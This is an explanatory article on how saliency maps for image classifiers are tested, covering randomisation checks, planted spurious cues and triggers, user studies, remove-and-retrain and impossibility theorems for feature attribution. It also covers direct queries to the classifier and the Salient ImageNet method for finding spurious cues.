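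In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they reproduced more than 95% of them. These networks had memorised their training images and could only guess on new ones. Their maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM differed clearly from those of a network trained on the correct labels. But guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the label, and integrated gradients still showed the digit's outline. Someone who saw only these last two kinds of map could think the classifier worked.

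### Objections to the randomisation test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that a trained network and a random one may produce the same map because the task is too easy. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to see, so a random network may respond to it, as a trained one should. The two maps would then agree even if the saliency method is good.

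They designed tasks in which the correct map differs from an untrained network's map. In one task, each picture contained two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a chosen group of five classes. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In their examples, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both photographs for networks without this training. Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on the classifier, although the evidence is mainly examples judged by eye.

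Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the way the test measures change. It often uses the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch and gives 1 for identical images and values near 0 for unrelated ones. One factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much maps A and B vary within the patch, σ_AB measures how closely they vary together, and C is a small constant. For two unrelated maps, σ_AB is 0. If both variances are 0.04 and C is 0.001, the factor is 0.001/0.081, or about 0.012. Low similarity counts as a pass, so a program that drew random dots without looking at the classifier would do extremely well. Gradients in these networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they passed.

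Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the top layers should leave a good map partly unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the even surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so the lake should stay dark in the map. They randomised a VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the output among the units of each layer in turn, back to the pixels. The maps still highlighted the outline of a fish but not the lake or the grass. In a ResNet-34, some connections bypass the randomised layer, and the scores for the 1,000 labels still correlated with the original ones.

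A different test reversed the ranking. When Binder and colleagues blurred the most highlighted regions, the classifier's output fell faster for guided backpropagation than for plain or integrated gradients. Blurring has the same problems as other ways of filling in a region, so this doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is better. But the randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods. It is more useful for rejecting a method whose maps never change on any task.

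*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights, as in 2018, but that the results depended on how the random weights were chosen.

### A planted background

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a fault by pasting all the birds in a training set onto photographs of sky and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds. A correct saliency map should therefore highlight the background.

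One test used SSIM to compare the maps from 15 methods on 190 pictures with two target maps. The first target assigned all the importance to the background and none to the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. A random map would score close to zero.

For the second target, they multiplied the first by each method's map of the background without the animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, but these scores are less convincing because the target comes partly from the method being tested. VarGrad, one of the two variants that had failed on the first target, had the highest score.

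The methods were less useful for finding wrong training labels. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, the maps for the mislabelled images closely resembled those from a network trained with the right labels (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99). They also found that maps from guided backpropagation and related methods don't depend on the weights in a network's upper layers. This is compatible with Yona and Greenfeld's result if their training on pairs of photographs changed the lower layers too.

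To find out whether people could use saliency maps, researchers asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs along with the classifier's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale.

For a normal classifier, the median ratings were 4 with plain gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For the classifier that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, but some still recommended the classifier. Participants more firmly rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

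### A cue that the user doesn't know about

The background test favoured saliency maps because the fault was visible and every test picture contained it. Someone checking a new classifier may have neither advantage, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared known with unknown cues in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background as the cue.

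To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added the cue to images the network had not given the associated label and measured how often its answer changed to that label. They called a network faulty if this happened in more than 85% of cases and normal if it happened in fewer than 10%. They then tested four saliency methods on both kinds of network.

The table gives the SSIM between each method's map and a target that highlights only the tag. All the images contain the tag, but only the faulty networks use it.

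| Method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network uses it (the first and third columns), but also when the network ignores it, so those two columns alone don't show that the maps work. For the dogs, the two sets of scores are almost the same, and plain gradients scored higher on the normal network, possibly because a tag has many sharp edges, which some of these methods mark regardless of the weights.

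Adebayo and colleagues also compared the faulty and normal networks on images without the tag, because a user who doesn't know about the cue would probably see only such images. On the hand X-rays, guided backpropagation produced very similar maps for the two networks, with an SSIM of 0.75. The other methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which the researchers classed as weak similarity. Although these maps differed, a user would have no normal network to compare with, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the images contained it.

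In one study, 200 people rated classifiers from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and only some learned about possible spurious cues. The faulty classifier got a median rating of 4 with no explanation. With SmoothGrad it got 3, whether or not participants knew about the possible cues. A normal classifier with SmoothGrad got 4. The maps may have made people more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the faulty classifier.

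Only one group rejected the faulty classifier, giving it a median rating of 2. These participants knew about the possible cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a label depends on a concept chosen in advance. TCAV also failed to reveal the blur, and users who didn't know about the cues rated the classifier 3.

Adebayo and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue. The image has to contain the cue, and the map has to be for the label associated with it. For the fly, this means drawing the map for "bee" on a picture that contains a flower. The false alarms are a reason to draw the same map for a classifier known not to use flowers, if one is available.

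### Planted triggers and an edge detector

Searching for unknown cues requires a method that can produce images no one has collected. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared such methods with saliency maps on a ResNet-50 in which they had planted 12 faults. Each fault made the network give an unrelated label to images with a certain trigger. The triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, visual styles that affected the whole image, or ordinary objects in the scene. Planting the faults lowered the network's overall accuracy by less than two percentage points, so a normal accuracy test would hardly have revealed them.

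For the saliency test, Casper and colleagues used images that contained a pasted trigger. They ran 16 methods on the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and measured how well each map matched the trigger's position. Fifteen of the 16 did not consistently outperform an edge detector. This test was easier than real use, because a user searching for an unknown fault wouldn't have such images.

Feature synthesis starts from the wrong label and searches for a visual feature that produces it. Some methods optimise a picture until it strongly activates one unit of the network. Others optimise a patch that changes the label when pasted into many images. The most successful of the seven existing methods changes the latent of an image generator, so that the patch looks more like a real object. Casper and colleagues added two variants, one that retrains the generator to produce many such patches and one that looks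 for natural images with similar effects.

They produced 100 pictures per method for each fault and kept the ten that worked best. People then saw these ten and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each of the nine methods had its own survey, a tenth survey used pictures from all of them, and 100 people answered each survey.

The generator-based methods and the search for natural images were among the best, but no method helped people find the right trigger more than half the time on average. Pictures of the network's inner units helped less than pictures made for the wrong label. No method generally worked well for triggers based on style. People did best when they saw the pictures from all nine methods, because different methods succeeded on different faults.

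These results can't directly rank saliency against synthesis, because the saliency methods had to match a position, while people judging the synthesised pictures had a list of possible answers. Casper and colleagues also warn that real faults may be harder to find than planted triggers, which usually affect the label strongly, and that 12 faults are a small sample.

Still, the two kinds of method can complement each other. Synthesis can suggest a cue that nobody has thought of, as long as the experimenter knows which wrong label the cue triggers. An image generator can then make realistic scenes with and without the cue, and a saliency map can help check which parts of those scenes the classifier responds to. The benchmark combined only synthesis methods, so it doesn't show how much the saliency map would add.

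### Removing the highlighted pixels and retraining

Another way to test a map is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the classifier gets worse. However, the classifier may get worse just because it has never seen images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, address this with a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

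1. Draw a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with a constant colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat this with other shares and other saliency methods.

Because the new network was trained on images with pixels missing, a large drop in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried information about the label. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each saliency method and share of pixels removed, to reduce the influence of chance. They also tested the procedure on artificial data, where they knew which inputs were informative. When they removed the uninformative inputs first, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the informative ones remained.

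If accuracy doesn't drop, the map may still be correct. When cues are redundant, the new network can learn the ones that remain, so accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. For example, if a classifier recognises bees entirely by the flower, a correct map highlights the flower. Once the flower is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the striped body instead and be just as accurate.

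*GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR tests a series of retrained networks, so it is more a measure of which features matter in the dataset than of which ones a particular network uses. ROAR can therefore compare saliency methods on average, but it can't confirm the cause of an existing classifier's mistake.

The retraining also takes a lot of compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five shares with three repetitions, which required 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, so the test used the small images of CIFAR-10. Integrated gradients did poorly, even though it satisfies completeness.

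*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had similar results on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM was among the best methods, perhaps because its maps are smooth. When the researchers smoothed the maps from their own method, that method did about as well as Grad-CAM.

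Smoothing adds no information about the classifier, so this improvement is suspicious. A likely explanation is that scattered missing pixels have neighbours with similar colours, which a network can use to infer what was removed, while using a smooth map removes whole regions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), which became a workshop paper in 2026, reports a persistent bias toward blurry maps in both ROAR and the related test ROAD.

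### Why completeness doesn't guarantee a useful answer

Besides being complete, integrated gradients is linear in the sense that if a network only adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's own function. SHAP, which applies Shapley values to a network's inputs, also has both properties.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that these properties don't make a method reliable for questions such as "Would the margin fall if the petals were slightly darker?" Their theorem rests on two assumptions:

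- The input can vary within a range around its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside this range. A black baseline usually does.
- The network could belong to a rich class of functions, in which any behaviour within that range can occur together with simple straight-line functions outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

To see how the proof works, suppose a classifier has only one input, the brightness of the petals, which is 0.5 in the picture and 0 in the baseline. The table shows four possible networks' margins, which change linearly between the listed points.

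| Effect of slightly brighter petals | Margin at 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin rises | −1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Margin falls | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| No change | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| No change | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With a single input, completeness means that the attribution must equal the picture's margin minus the baseline's margin. The first three networks therefore all have an attribution of 3, although brighter petals raise the margin in one, lower it in another and have no effect in the third. The last two networks behave identically near the picture but have different attributions. The attribution correctly gives the change in margin from black petals to the present ones, but not the effect of a smaller change.

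Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two behaviours near the picture, there are networks that differ in exactly this way and still have the same attribution. This also holds for groups of inputs, such as all the pixels of a flower. They express the result with two probabilities. Specificity is the chance of correctly concluding that an input has no effect, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly concluding that it has one, each for the least favourable network. For any rule based only on a complete and linear attribution,

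specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering "it has an effect" gives 0 + 1 = 1. Without further assumptions, the attribution is therefore not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that every such map is wrong. These methods may work better on real networks than on the ones in the proof. A linear network, for instance, is simple enough for them to describe correctly. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they aren't complete. Gradients do show the effect of extremely small changes, but not the effect of removing a flower.

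Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and recorded whether the output rose or fell and how much it varied. Predictions based on integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing, as were those based on plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. On tabular data with far fewer inputs, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. The image test is weak evidence about whole objects, because changing one pixel usually has a tiny effect that is hard to predict.

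*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies when inputs are strongly correlated. Equally good models can then depend on different inputs, so no complete ranking of the inputs can be both faithful to each model and the same for all of them. The paper's examples are decision trees and simple linear models, not image classifiers. The result matters when someone retrains a classifier and expects the same explanation. If flowers and green backgrounds nearly always occur together in training, one network may rely on the flowers and the next on the background.

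### Querying the classifier directly

In the petal example, running the first three networks at a brightness of 0.6 gives margins of 2.6, 1 and 2, which tells them apart. The theorem doesn't apply to this test because the experimenter makes the change and measures its effect instead of inferring it from a summary, so two networks that respond differently to the change must give different results.

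Direct queries become expensive when the change is vague. Suppose the question is whether any change to an input within a range δ can alter the output by at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output changes by at most L for each unit of the input. If n randomly chosen values are tested, the chance of detecting such an effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never reports an effect that doesn't exist. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. But if ten inputs can change together, detecting an effect with more than 90% probability takes about 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially with further inputs.

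A specific change, such as replacing the flower with grass, avoids this search because the experimenter needs only the margins before and after.

A saliency map can still help an experimenter choose which change to test. If a picture contains 20 objects and the map ranks the responsible one among the first three, the experimenter may find it within three edits. If the map is wrong, the edits will have little effect, and the experimenter loses some time but doesn't accept a false explanation.

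### Where heat maps have helped

The most extensive practical success is Salient ImageNet, which Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi introduced in 2021 to find spurious cues without having people describe every photograph. For each label, they selected the features that mattered most from the last layer before the scores in a network trained to resist tiny pixel changes. They then picked the photographs that activated each feature most strongly and drew heat maps of where it was active.

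Paid workers looked at these images and decided whether the highlighted part belonged to the object or only appeared with it. For "band aid", one highlighted part was the fingers. A small number of these labels was enough to mark regions in many more photographs where the same feature was active. Singla and Feizi then added noise to those regions and measured how much accuracy fell, which showed that several common classifiers relied on spurious cues.

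The workers did not know the cues in advance, unlike the people for whom maps worked best in the 2022 study. The maps probably still worked for them because of how the images were selected. All the photographs for a feature activated it strongly, so a worker could look for what the highlighted regions had in common. Participants in the 2022 study had to judge a whole classifier from maps that could highlight something different in each image.

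Evidence from newer tests is more limited. Contrastive maps did well when Eriksson and colleagues tested them on bird species in 2025, but the network was a VGG-16, an architecture from 2014.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tests a newer kind of classifier, a vision transformer called HiT, designed to make each patch's contribution easier to trace. Randomising its weights changed its saliency maps substantially, which the researchers take as a sign that the maps show what the model uses. Given the objections of Binder and colleagues, the result supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights. A better test would be to plant a cue in the images, especially if the maps were also compared with those of a HiT model trained to ignore the same cue.

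One could apply Salient ImageNet's approach to the flies by drawing saliency maps for a few dozen generated pictures that the classifier labels "bee" and looking for what the highlighted regions have in common.
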